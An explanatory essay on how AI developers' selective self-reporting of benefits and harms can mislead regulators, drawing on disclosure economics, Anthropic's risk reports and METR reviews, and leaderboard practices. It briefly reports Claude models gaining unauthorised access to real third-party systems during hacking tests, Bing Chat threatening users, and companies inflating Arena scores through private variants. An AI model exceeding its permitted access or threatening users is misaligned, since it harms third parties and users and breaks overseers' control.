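# Selection bias when AI developers report their own benefits and harms

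## What developers report and how regulators use it

Companies that develop AI systems also produce most of the published evidence about how those systems behave. They run the tests, hold the usage records and write the documents that legislators and agencies later rely on. This allows selection bias, which is error that arises when the cases people see differ systematically from those they do not see. A regulator can therefore get a distorted picture of a technology even if every document it reads is accurate.

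A case from 2026 shows how small the omission can be. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the central estimate in the company's private version of the report was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version and calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

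METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The public statement about the risk was true but left out this doubt. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

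### Terms, and the difference between selection and lying

Voluntary disclosure is information a developer publishes without a legal duty to do so. Self-administered reporting is a wider category that includes any reporting, voluntary or mandatory, in which the developer itself detects, classifies and describes the events. A law can require a company to report serious incidents, but the company still finds them, judges whether they are serious and writes the account.

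Interpreting a count of reported events requires two other quantities, the reporting rate and the denominator. The reporting rate is the share of true events of a given kind that reach the regulator or the public. The denominator is the amount of use, such as miles driven, conversations held or prescriptions issued. The true rate of events is the number of reports divided by the reporting rate, then divided by the denominator.

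In an invented example, developer A publishes 40 incidents and developer B publishes 10, so B looks four times safer. But A's users held 80 million conversations and B's held only 10 million, so the published rates are 0.5 and 1 per million. If A reports half of its incidents and B reports one in twenty, the true totals are 80 and 200, or 1 and 20 per million conversations, which means B's system fails 20 times as often. In practice, developers often don't publish how many conversations their systems handle, and nobody can measure the reporting rate directly because that would require a list of the unreported incidents.

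Selective reporting doesn't require false statements. A developer could try a product in twenty hospitals, see an improvement in five, and publish accurate results from only those five. Developers can also skew the evidence by publishing nothing. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a browsing assistant that was sometimes aggressive and threatened its users. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that Microsoft patched the faults but never published a report on what had caused them. Researchers who wanted to learn from the episode had little information to study.

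Selection bias doesn't require a motive. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous use. The company could not have reported the problem during those months even if it had wanted to.

At the other extreme, selective reporting becomes deception. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) describe how ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company's public statements stressed uncertainty. They add that they do not assume AI companies share those motives. That caution is fair, but motive matters less to a regulator than it might seem, because the same data are missing whether or not a company withheld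 them deliberately.

### The main kinds of report

Five kinds of document carry most of what developers disclose. They differ a good deal in how much anyone outside the company checks.

| Report | Who writes it | Who reads it | What outsiders check |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card or model card: test results and safeguards for one model | The developer, usually at release | Researchers, business customers, policymakers | Varies; some developers bring in outside testers, on terms they agree with them |
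| Risk report: an argument about how dangerous the company's models are | The developer | The public, often with redactions; chosen reviewers may see more | The reasoning, and sometimes non-public evidence |
| Benefit study: usage, time saved, accuracy gained | The developer, alone or with partners | Customers, journalists, officials | The published method; the raw usage data usually stay inside |
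| Incident report: an account of a harm or failure | The developer; some systems also accept reports from users | Agencies, affected parties, the public | Little, unless someone else holds records of the event |
| Securities filing: business, finances and risks | The company, with its lawyers and auditors | Investors and the securities regulator | Auditors check the accounts, but not claims about model safety |

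System cards already shape policy. Bommasani and colleagues cited the companies' cards to show that evidence of serious risk had grown since 2024. OpenAI had rated its risk as "Medium" in several categories, Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger safeguards, and Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Such statements carry some weight because they seem to run against the companies' commercial interest, but Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, mentions a cynical reading in which company leaders stress the dangers to present themselves as the only people able to manage them.

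Risk reports come closest to a reasoned case that a reviewer can test. Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages and has sections on its own limitations and on what the company redacted. Reviewers sometimes disagree with these reports. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the February 2026 edition did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. But a reviewer who starts from the developer's text also starts from the developer's choice of what to include, and may test only the argument. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

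Outsiders can also write the report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to take part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the dangers from AI agents inside the companies.

Benefit studies and securities filings reach officials less directly. Anthropic's Economic Index, a study of how people use Claude, found usage concentrated on software development and technical writing, and Bommasani and colleagues drew on it to describe how AI spreads through the economy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that in October 2026 Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration document that a company submits before it sells shares to the public, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The law penalises material misstatements in such a filing, so the people who write it have a reason to be careful that the author of a blog post lacks.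 But the filing is written for investors, who may care little about a harm that costs the company nothing.

### From event to rule

An event involving an AI system must pass through six steps before it can change a regulation. A group of incidents at Anthropic illustrates the early steps.

1. **The event happens.** During tests of hacking skill, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.
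2. **Someone detects it.** In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explains that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts turned up three incidents and missed a fourth. Staff found that one in August, while they were assembling transcripts to share with METR. It dated from January.
3. **Someone classifies it.** The developer decides whether the event counts as an incident and how severe it was. Anthropic went on to search about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found no further cases "of similar or worse severity". That wording leaves open how many milder ones there were.
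4. **The developer discloses it.** Anthropic described three incidents on July 30 and the fourth on September 9, and notified the affected parties.
5. **An official reads it.** Agencies have limited staff, and a report that nobody analyses has no more effect than one that nobody sent.
6. **A rule changes.** It may tighten or loosen, as in Utah's prescribing pilots, where the state relaxed rules for companies whose AI handles prescriptions. Often the rule stays as it was.

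Losses at each step multiply, so a low reporting rate can arise without any single step looking scandalous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company detects 60 percent of a certain kind of failure, classes half of those as incidents and discloses half of those incidents. It then reports 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15 percent, of the failures. These losses can also distort the reported ratio of benefits to harms. If 90 percent of good results and 15 percent of bad ones are reported, a technology that produces equal numbers of each will seem to produce six benefits for every harm.

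### Why regulators depend on developers

Regulators depend on AI developers for records, because the developers' logs hold the fullest account of users' conversations with chatbots. An agency that wants to know how often a model gives dangerous advice has no comparable source of its own. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) says that private companies hold most information about how AI systems perform after release, and that policymakers can't get access to it. Testing before release can't fill this gap, because models still behave in ways that surprise even their developers once people start using them.

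AI developers publish least about the effects of their models in use. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores 14 major developers on how much they make public, gave them an average of 15 percent in this area, compared with 34 percent for training data and 31 percent for risk mitigation. Bommasani and colleagues, who cite these scores, note that the index is itself based on reports the developers submit.

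Expertise is also a problem, because the people who know how a model was trained, which tests it failed and what its safeguards miss mostly work for the company that made it. Independent researchers could supply some of that knowledge, but companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research on their products, and researchers who try it risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection from such penalties. Outsiders also learn about models late, since a company may use a model internally for some time before the public hears of it, and some models are never released.

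### Trust but verify

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of large models, and asked three academic and policy leaders what to do instead. Their working group's California Report, published in June 2025, accepts that regulators depend on developers for information and proposes an approach called "trust but verify". The report argues that policy should get developers to publish what they know, because they understand their technology best. It also argues that someone independent should be able to check their claims, because developers have an interest in how their technology is perceived.

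Bommasani and colleagues favour checking developers' reports through third-party evaluation, meaning tests run by people outside the developer and its contractors. Outsiders are more numerous than any internal team, have more varied backgrounds, and have no commercial tie to the result. The working group also recommends legal protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting adverse events, the harms that appear once a product is in use. It warns that developers can disclose only what they know.

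Those additions matter because an auditor who checks only whether claims are true could pass every sentence in a selectively written report. To catch an omission, the auditor needs some view of the material the company chose from, through the logs, the full list of tests, or an employee willing to talk about them.

By November 2026, California had enacted the approach in SB 53, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting it into practice. The guide restates what the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI called the evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that an early response may lock in rules that don't work, while a late one may leave society exposed to serious harm. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues propose that the law should first aim to produce evidence. Companies would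 design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies would have the power to verify what they say. They concede that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

The guide also illustrates how few people have the relevant knowledge. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report and helped write its successor, has since moved to Anthropic, and one of the advisers has moved to OpenAI. The authors disclose both moves, which don't discredit the analysis but do show how little separation there is between verifiers and the developers they verify.

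### Should rules wait for evidence?

One argument for waiting to regulate is that a rule that forbids or delays a product imposes its burden at once, and if the danger turns out to be imaginary, the public has given up real benefits for nothing. When Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, they wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of the mass-casualty harms it addressed. Newsom's veto message likewise called for an approach based on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado wants regulators to establish AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what existing computer systems already pose, before taking a new approach. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe mean little because there are no past data to calibrate them against. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors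 made the narrower argument that if policymakers want "highly committal" policy, the risks behind it should meet a high standard of evidence.

Casper and colleagues, who collect these statements, accept that evidence is indispensable but object that the available evidence is not a fair sample. Companies disclose selectively. Harms that are hard to measure attract less study than those that are easy to measure, and a harm without precedent leaves no data until it occurs. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had completed nine successful launches before the 1986 disaster. The research community has similar biases. Casper and colleagues cite a study of 100 influential machine-learning papers in which values such as performance far outweighed user rights and ethical principles. Much of the field also takes money from the firms that regulation would affect. Five of the 2024 article's seventeen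 authors had for-profit industry affiliations that it did not disclose. A high standard of proof therefore favours whoever controls the evidence, and the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how developers go about their work, as nutrition labeling rules do for food companies. Thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner, because process regulation produces the missing information. Casper and colleagues list fifteen process measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk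 assessments, monitoring after release, and incident reporting.

Companies can object that reporting requirements will create heavy paperwork and later lead to bans. Casper and colleagues answer the first objection by arguing that the leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. They answer the second by arguing that if the information persuades lawmakers to go further, evidence-based policy has worked as intended. The second answer is stronger, because the first relies on the practices of a few large companies, and the paper doesn't estimate what the requirements would cost a small one.

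The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani was lead author of the 2024 article and a lead writer of the California Report, which recommends transparency duties and adverse event reporting because the evidence is thin. The camps still disagree about substantive limits, where the objection about biased evidence proves less than its supporters sometimes imply. It shows that a lack of documented harm is weak reassurance when the developer holds the records, but not that harm exists.

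## Why a company discloses some results and withholds others

AI developers withhold some results, and customers and officials don't simply assume the worst when they do. Economists studying salesmen and share prices around 1980 first concluded that a seller who isn't allowed to lie will tell buyers almost everything, even if no law requires it, because buyers would treat silence as bad news. The reasons this result doesn't hold for AI developers explain much of what they publish.

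### The unravelling result

Suppose five developers each sell a chatbot that answers medical questions, and a reliable test would give their products safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each developer knows its own score and may publish it or withhold it, but may not publish a false one. Hospitals know the five scores but not which product has which, and they pay in proportion to the score they expect.

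1. If all five stay silent, hospitals expect the average, 60. The developers with 80 and 100 would earn more by publishing, so they publish.
2. Silence now comes only from products that score 20, 40 or 60, and hospitals expect 40 from a silent developer. The developer with 60 publishes.
3. That leaves 20 and 40, with an average of 30, so the developer with 40 publishes too.
4. Only the worst product is left. Hospitals know what its developer's silence means, so hiding gains it nothing.

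Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated it with a monopolist who sells boxes that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. If the seller announces that a box holds "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that it holds six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller announces nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Grossman chose a seller who faces no competition and will never meet the buyer again, since such a seller has the most to gain from misleading people. He found that even this seller discloses everything. A law against lying would then make a law requiring disclosure unnecessary.

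Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion with what he called a persuasion game. One of his examples was a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator. In the game, the interested party can report or conceal any fact it holds, but can't misreport it. The decision-maker assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, so the interested party does best by disclosing everything.

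All this depends on demanding assumptions. The company must tell the truth, and publishing and checking a result must cost nothing. Readers must know that the company has the result, and they must follow the reasoning through. Grossman's main example was a diamond's weight, which anyone can check with a scale. He contrasted it with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague for a patient to verify. A developer's claim that its model is "safe" is closer to the doctor's claim.

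Milgrom also explicitly assumed that the buyer can verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know". Nobody outside an AI company can verify such a statement from the company without a complete list of the tests it ran.

He also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The seller then shows the most favourable ones, and a rational buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. A developer that runs 200 tests and puts ten in its launch announcement is in a similar position. The buyer isn't fooled but still can't tell whether the other 190 results were slightly worse or terrible. Publishing all 200 in a long technical document would help only if officials had time to read it.

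### Where unravelling fails

The simplest way to stop the process is to make disclosure expensive. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a Stanford course, works through a model that Robert Verrecchia published in 1983. Publishing costs a company an amount *c*. The company therefore publishes only if its result beats the value readers assign to silence by at least *c*. The cut-off *T* satisfies

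*T* − *c* = the average of all results below *T*.

If results are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the average result below *T* is *T*/2, so *T* equals 2*c*. If publishing costs the equivalent of 15 points, every company that scores below 30 stays silent. Readers then expect a silent company to have scored 15 on average, which is also what a company scoring 30 would have left after subtracting the cost of publishing. If the cost is 50 or more, no company publishes.

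Staff time is probably a minor part of what an AI developer loses by disclosing results. A detailed account of a model's weaknesses can also help attackers, and an account of its strengths can help rivals, which is the reason Anthropic gave for redacting evidence about its research speedup. In slides on Verrecchia's paper, Christina Zhu describes the consequence for readers as noise. They can't tell whether a company is hiding bad news or has decent news that didn't outweigh the drawbacks of publishing. Security redactions create the same difficulty, because the security concern is often real.

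Critics have asked why disclosure should cost a company the same for every result. Smith explains that good news about a company's private advantage, such as a cheaper process, may discourage competitors, so the company is glad to announce it. But good news about a market that anyone can enter tends to attract competitors, which gives the company a reason to withhold it. This matters for AI because a breakthrough could either discourage competitors or attract them.

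**Does the company have the information?** *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) gives one explanation for why managers withhold facts even when disclosing them wouldn't affect the firm's future earnings: outsiders don't know whether the manager has any facts to withhold. Managers who know nothing can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

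Even a small chance that a company has no result allows companies that do have one to hide poor results. Let *p* be the probability that the company has no result. If results again lie evenly between 0 and 100 and publishing is free, the equation in Smith's lecture gives a cut-off of 100√*p* / (1 + √*p*), and informed companies hide everything below it. The cut-off is about 41 when *p* is 50 percent, 31 when it is 20 percent, and 9 when it is 1 percent.

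Smith considers this model a better fit for drug trials than for company earnings, since a firm almost certainly knows something about its own earnings. AI testing looks more like drug trials, because outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer has checked if its chatbot reinforces delusions in vulnerable users, or whether the check has finished. Developers also miss problems often enough for ignorance to be believable. Anthropic went eleven months without noticing the gap in its safety filter, and a company that did notice such a gap could stay quiet and look the same from outside.

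A company has a reason to avoid looking for harms when bad results would be hard to withhold. The law may require it to report the harms it knows about, a court may order it to hand over internal messages, or an employee may leak the results. If it can withhold bad results without consequence, testing doesn't hurt the company, because it can publish only the good ones.

A duty to report known harms can discourage a company from learning about them, unless outsiders have a decent chance of finding them on their own. Suppose a developer sees a one in five chance that its chatbot worsens eating disorders in some users. If it searches and finds the problem, it must report it, at a cost of $10 million in repairs and lost sales. If it finds nothing, it gains $1 million in goodwill. Searching therefore loses $1.2 million on average (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), not counting the cost of the search itself.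 But if an unreported problem would cost $50 million when exposed by a journalist or a lawsuit, searching becomes the less expensive choice once the chance of exposure, if the problem exists, exceeds 12 percent.

Experiments can directly test the remaining assumption, that readers infer enough from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a simple game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information, and a receiver acted on the disclosure or its absence. The researchers also asked the players about their beliefs. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback.

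In the example of the five medical chatbots, credulous hospitals can leave careful ones less informed. Suppose half of the hospitals treat silence as neutral and expect a score of 60, while the other half reason correctly. If the developers with scores of 20 and 40 both stay silent, the careful hospitals expect 30. The average expectation is then 45, which is more than the developer with 40 would get by publishing, so that developer stays silent and disclosure stops one step early. Even the careful hospitals can't tell the two products apart.

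An agency has specialists and lawyers, so it may be less trusting than a player in an experiment. The lack of feedback is still worrying, because a player can learn after each round what the sender held back, but an official who reads a system card may never find out what it omitted and so can't learn how suspicious to be. If developers judge their readers as accurately as the senders did, they will also know roughly how much they can leave out.

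### The arithmetic of unequal reporting

These failures affect good and bad results differently, and the size of the distortion is easy to calculate:

reported benefit-to-harm ratio = true ratio × (benefit reporting rate ÷ harm reporting rate).

Suppose a system produces 100 benefits and 40 harms, a true ratio of 2.5. The developer reports 90 percent of the benefits and 10 percent of the harms. The public sees 90 benefits and 4 harms, a ratio of 22.5. This is nine times the true ratio, even though every report is accurate.

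Underreporting doesn't distort the ratio of benefits to harms if a company reports the same share of each. A company with 100 benefits and 40 harms that reported a tenth of each would publish 10 and 4, and the ratio would still be 2.5. If it instead reported 90% of its benefits and 10% of its harms, the published ratio would be 22.5, and more data wouldn't correct it. With a thousand times as many users, the company would publish 90,000 benefits and 4,000 harms. The ratio would still be 22.5, but an official might trust it more because the sample is so large.

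An official who knew what share of benefits and what share of harms a company reports could correct for the distortion. In practice the share of harms is harder to learn, and the estimated ratio of benefits to harms depends heavily on it. Suppose the 90 reported benefits represent 100 real ones. Four reported harms could represent 8 real ones if the company reports half of them, or 80 if it reports one in twenty. The true ratio would be 12.5 in the first case, which might lead an official to relax a rule, and 1.25 in the second, which might lead the official to withdraw a product.

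The formula also shows how a company can suffer for improving its reporting. If it goes from reporting 10 percent of harms to 20 percent while the system stays the same, published harms double and the apparent ratio falls to 11.25. A newspaper could easily describe that as a decline in safety.

Even with better reporting, a ratio of counts gives a saved half-hour and a wrong dose of insulin equal weight, so someone still has to decide how much each matters.

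### What can be inferred from an absence of reports

A company with no reported incidents may have a safe system or a poor reporting process. Suppose incidents happen independently, with *L* expected over some period, and each has the same probability *r* of reaching the regulator. The probability that the regulator receives no reports is then exp(−*Lr*). The table compares a dangerous system, expected to have five incidents a year, with a safer one, expected to have 0.5.

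| Reporting rate | Chance of a year without reports, dangerous system (*L* = 5) | Chance of a year without reports, safer system (*L* = 0.5) | How strongly silence favours the safer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.7% | 61% | 90 to 1 |
| 50% | 8% | 78% | 9.5 to 1 |
| 5% | 78% | 98% | 1.25 to 1 |

Suppose an official initially thinks a new system is equally likely to be the dangerous kind or the safer kind. If every incident is reported, a year with no reports raises the probability that it is the safer kind from 50 to 99 percent. If only 5 percent of incidents are reported, a year with no reports raises it to just 56 percent. The official would then need twenty years without reports to learn as much as from one such year under full reporting.

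The table uses the same reporting rate for both systems, which is a generous assumption. Suppose the company with the safer system reports everything and the company with the dangerous one reports 5 percent. The safer system then has a 61 percent chance of a year with no reports and the dangerous system has a 78 percent chance, so a year with no reports is weak evidence that a system is the dangerous one.

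Silence is damning in Grossman's example because the seller certainly knows how many apples are in the box and declines to say. An agency that waits for incident reports usually doesn't know whether there was anything to report, so it can infer less from silence. It can move closer to Grossman's case by asking a specific question, such as whether the company ran a particular test last spring and what it found, because a refusal to answer is much more informative than an absence of reports.

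### Why companies publish bad news

Companies publish unflattering results more often than simple models predict. Smith cites a 2020 paper by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that voluntary disclosure models can't account for how often managers forecast bad news. Those models assume that managers care only about the current share price. A manager who expects to stay in business also values a reputation for being forthcoming, and may fear a lawsuit for withholding information from investors.

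AI developers have reasons both to disclose failures and to withhold them. A company that sells to banks and governments needs them to believe its next safety report, and admitting a failure is one way to earn their trust. Anthropic's disclosure of the fourth intrusion, which its first search had missed, was embarrassing, but it probably made the company's other statements more credible. But once readers trust a company to report its failures, they start to treat its silence as good news, so the company has more to gain from a later omission.

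Liability for concealment gives companies a direct incentive to disclose, but it can also lead to disclosures that contain little information about the company making them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that compares AI incidents with corporate filings, found that the share of companies disclosing any harm from AI rose from 13 percent at the end of 2022 to 57 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Companies rarely began to disclose a type of risk after an incident of their own. Most started disclosing AI risks at around the same time, after the release of ChatGPT. A filing's discussion of AI risk may therefore reflect what other companies were writing that year.

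### Are risk warnings a form of marketing?

Some alarming disclosures might be profitable. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing, a programme to help defenders fix the flaws. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later called the way Anthropic presented the model "fear-based marketing". The accusation is understandable because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release also tells customers and investors that the model is very capable.

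Some also suspect that warnings help incumbents. If the warnings lead to licences and compulsory testing, a company with thousands of staff can afford the expense, but a start-up perhaps can't.

One reply is that a company's motive doesn't settle whether its warning is true. Software maintainers can check whether a reported flaw exists, and they need to fix a real one even if the announcement also helped sell subscriptions. Altman also runs a competitor, so he has a reason to play down a rival's achievement. This reply works best for warnings that come with evidence. It gives little support to a prediction that next year's models will be dangerous, because nobody can check that yet.

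Publishing a warning can also weaken a company's competitive position. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it. Publication lets defenders protect themselves, but it also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory may be ahead, and the competitor may respond by speeding up its own research. In the model, a more advanced laboratory withholds its findings more often because it has a more valuable lead to lose.

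As a numerical example of the model, suppose 60 percent of the laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, and a competitor will speed up after a warning only if it thinks the laboratory that issued it is at least 50 percent likely to be advanced. If the competitor speeds up, an advanced laboratory's payoff falls by 2 units and any other laboratory's falls by 1. Publishing a finding as a warning raises either type's payoff by 2, and preparing the warning lowers it by an amount spread evenly between 0 and 10. In equilibrium, the competitor speeds up after half of all warnings. Advanced laboratories publish 10 percent of their dangerous findings and the others publish 15 percent, so only half of the published warnings come from advanced laboratories.

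If a subsidy raises the benefit of warning from 2 to 3, the publication rates rise to 15 and 22.5 percent, and half of the warnings still come from advanced laboratories. An official who monitors the reports would see more warnings from the same mix of laboratories. But the competitor now speeds up after 75 percent of warnings, and the chance that a dangerous finding sets off a race more than doubles, from 6 to 13.5 percent.

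In Ding's model, if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it will warn only when the protection outweighs the extra racing the warning causes. Voluntary warnings then reduce the expected risk of an accident. That may no longer hold if the laboratory also gets an outside reward, such as a subsidy or free publicity. So if a company issues a warning largely for the attention, as the marketing accusation claims, even an accurate warning might do more harm than good.

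There is little evidence that warnings provoke rivals. Ding notes that OpenAI expanded its own programme for giving trusted users access to cybersecurity tools shortly after Anthropic's announcement, but public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI reported that it launched an effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, but it was responding to news of progress, not to a safety warning. In the model, a warning also reveals only the hazard, whereas Anthropic published benchmark results with its warning, so competitors didn't have to guess.

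### When the bias understates harm

On balance, developers very probably understate ordinary harms to users. Disclosing that a chatbot gives bad medical advice or deepens someone's dependence on it doesn't make its developer look technically skilled. These harms are also spread among many people who may never connect them with the product. The developer can plausibly say that it didn't know, and may have preferred not to find out. Concerns about reputation and liability give it a reason to disclose, but mainly where a journalist, a court or another agency might discover the harm independently.

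It is unclear whether companies overreport or underreport dangerous capabilities. They can gain publicity and political influence by announcing alarming results, but they also have reason to stay silent if they fear helping attackers, alerting rivals or inviting restrictions. No one has measured which incentive is stronger. A company could also do both at once, exaggerating the danger of a product it is about to sell while saying nothing about a more powerful system that it uses only internally. If Ding is right that the most advanced laboratories have the most reason to withhold, officials could be hearing too many warnings overall and still miss the most important ones.

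## How claims of benefit become overstated

Every claim that an AI product is beneficial depends on someone's choice of model version, test, users, comparison, outcome to count and judge. Each choice may look reasonable on its own, but if each of the six makes the benefit look 20 percent larger, the published benefit will be about three times the real one (1.2⁶ ≈ 2.99). The best-documented cases of selective reporting come from drug trials, but there are now examples from AI for each of these choices.

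### Which version of the model

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that opened in 2023, ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each AI model's opponents. The method assumes that the votes are an unbiased sample of how each AI model performs.

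Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the Arena had undermined this assumption by letting a few companies enter several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants in March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on the Arena's separate image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard and the start-up Reka had one. The researchers found no private entries from academic laboratories.

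Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even when all the variants are equally good. An Arena score depends partly on luck, because it varies with which visitors voted and what they asked. If the luck follows a normal curve, a single variant has a 2.3 percent chance of scoring more than two standard deviations above its true level. The chance that at least one of the 27 variants does so is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or 46 percent. On average, the best of 27 scores is 2.0 standard deviations too high. The first few extra variants add the most inflation, which averages 0.56 standard deviations with two variants, 1.54 with ten and 2.25 with fifty.

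To see how much luck affects scores, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the company where several of them work. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If those are 95 percent intervals, one standard deviation is a little under 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 21 points from luck alone. Real variants also differ in quality, which widens the spread. Two candidate versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

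Part of that gain is real. A company that tests two different models and releases the better one has improved its product, and only the part of the score due to luck is misleading. A fresh round of votes on the chosen variant would remove that part. The problem is worse if the company tests one version and releases another, and Singh and colleagues say the Arena gave no guarantee against this. Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry, for example, was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model the public could download.

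The researchers couldn't see how Meta's private variants scored, so they can't say how much Meta gained. They also report their simulation results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in a summary but about 50 points from twenty in the main text. They acknowledge that Cohere competes on the leaderboard.

The Arena's operators rejected much of the criticism. They replied that any company was free to submit more models. They also said it made no sense to publish scores for models the public couldn't use, and didn't accept the main recommendation, which was to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. They had already tightened their rules after the Llama 4 episode, and they said they would write a new algorithm for deciding how often each model appears. Their reply doesn't solve the statistical problem, because a company that sees 27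 scores before deciding what to release still benefits from luck, unless the published score counts only votes cast after that decision.

### Which benchmark

A developer can raise a model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, without improving the model much elsewhere. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 percent. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but its performance on other tasks improved little. A developer that reported only the ArenaHard result in a press release could truthfully say that the model's win rate had doubled.

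Developers also choose which subjects to test. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 183 later sources, mostly by outsiders. It looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labour behind training data and moderation. Developers' own coverage was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

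Developers told the researchers in interviews that they gave such disclosures low priority unless these helped sell the product or satisfied a regulator. Outsiders can't fill every gap, because only the developer knows where its data came from or what training cost. A table of high scores may therefore describe the benefits well but omit most of the drawbacks a reader would want to weigh against them.

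Even a relevant benchmark can fail to measure what users care about. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) notes that language models went from finding under 20 percent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic security benchmark, to over 85 percent in less than two years. That is a real advance, but software maintainers also need to know how many false alarms they will have to read for each actual flaw, which a score for flaws found doesn't measure.

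### Which users

Many productivity claims come from asking people whether a product saved them time. Between February and June 2025, METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, ran a randomised trial to test how reliable such answers are. It recruited 16 experienced software developers and paid them $150 an hour to work on open-source projects, Fortune reported. The developers listed their planned tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. It then compared how long the two groups of tasks took.

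The developers expected AI to shorten their work by 24 percent, and afterward they believed it had done so by 20 percent. According to METR (2026), the tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* attributes the slowdown to time spent correcting errors, steering the AI and waiting for it.

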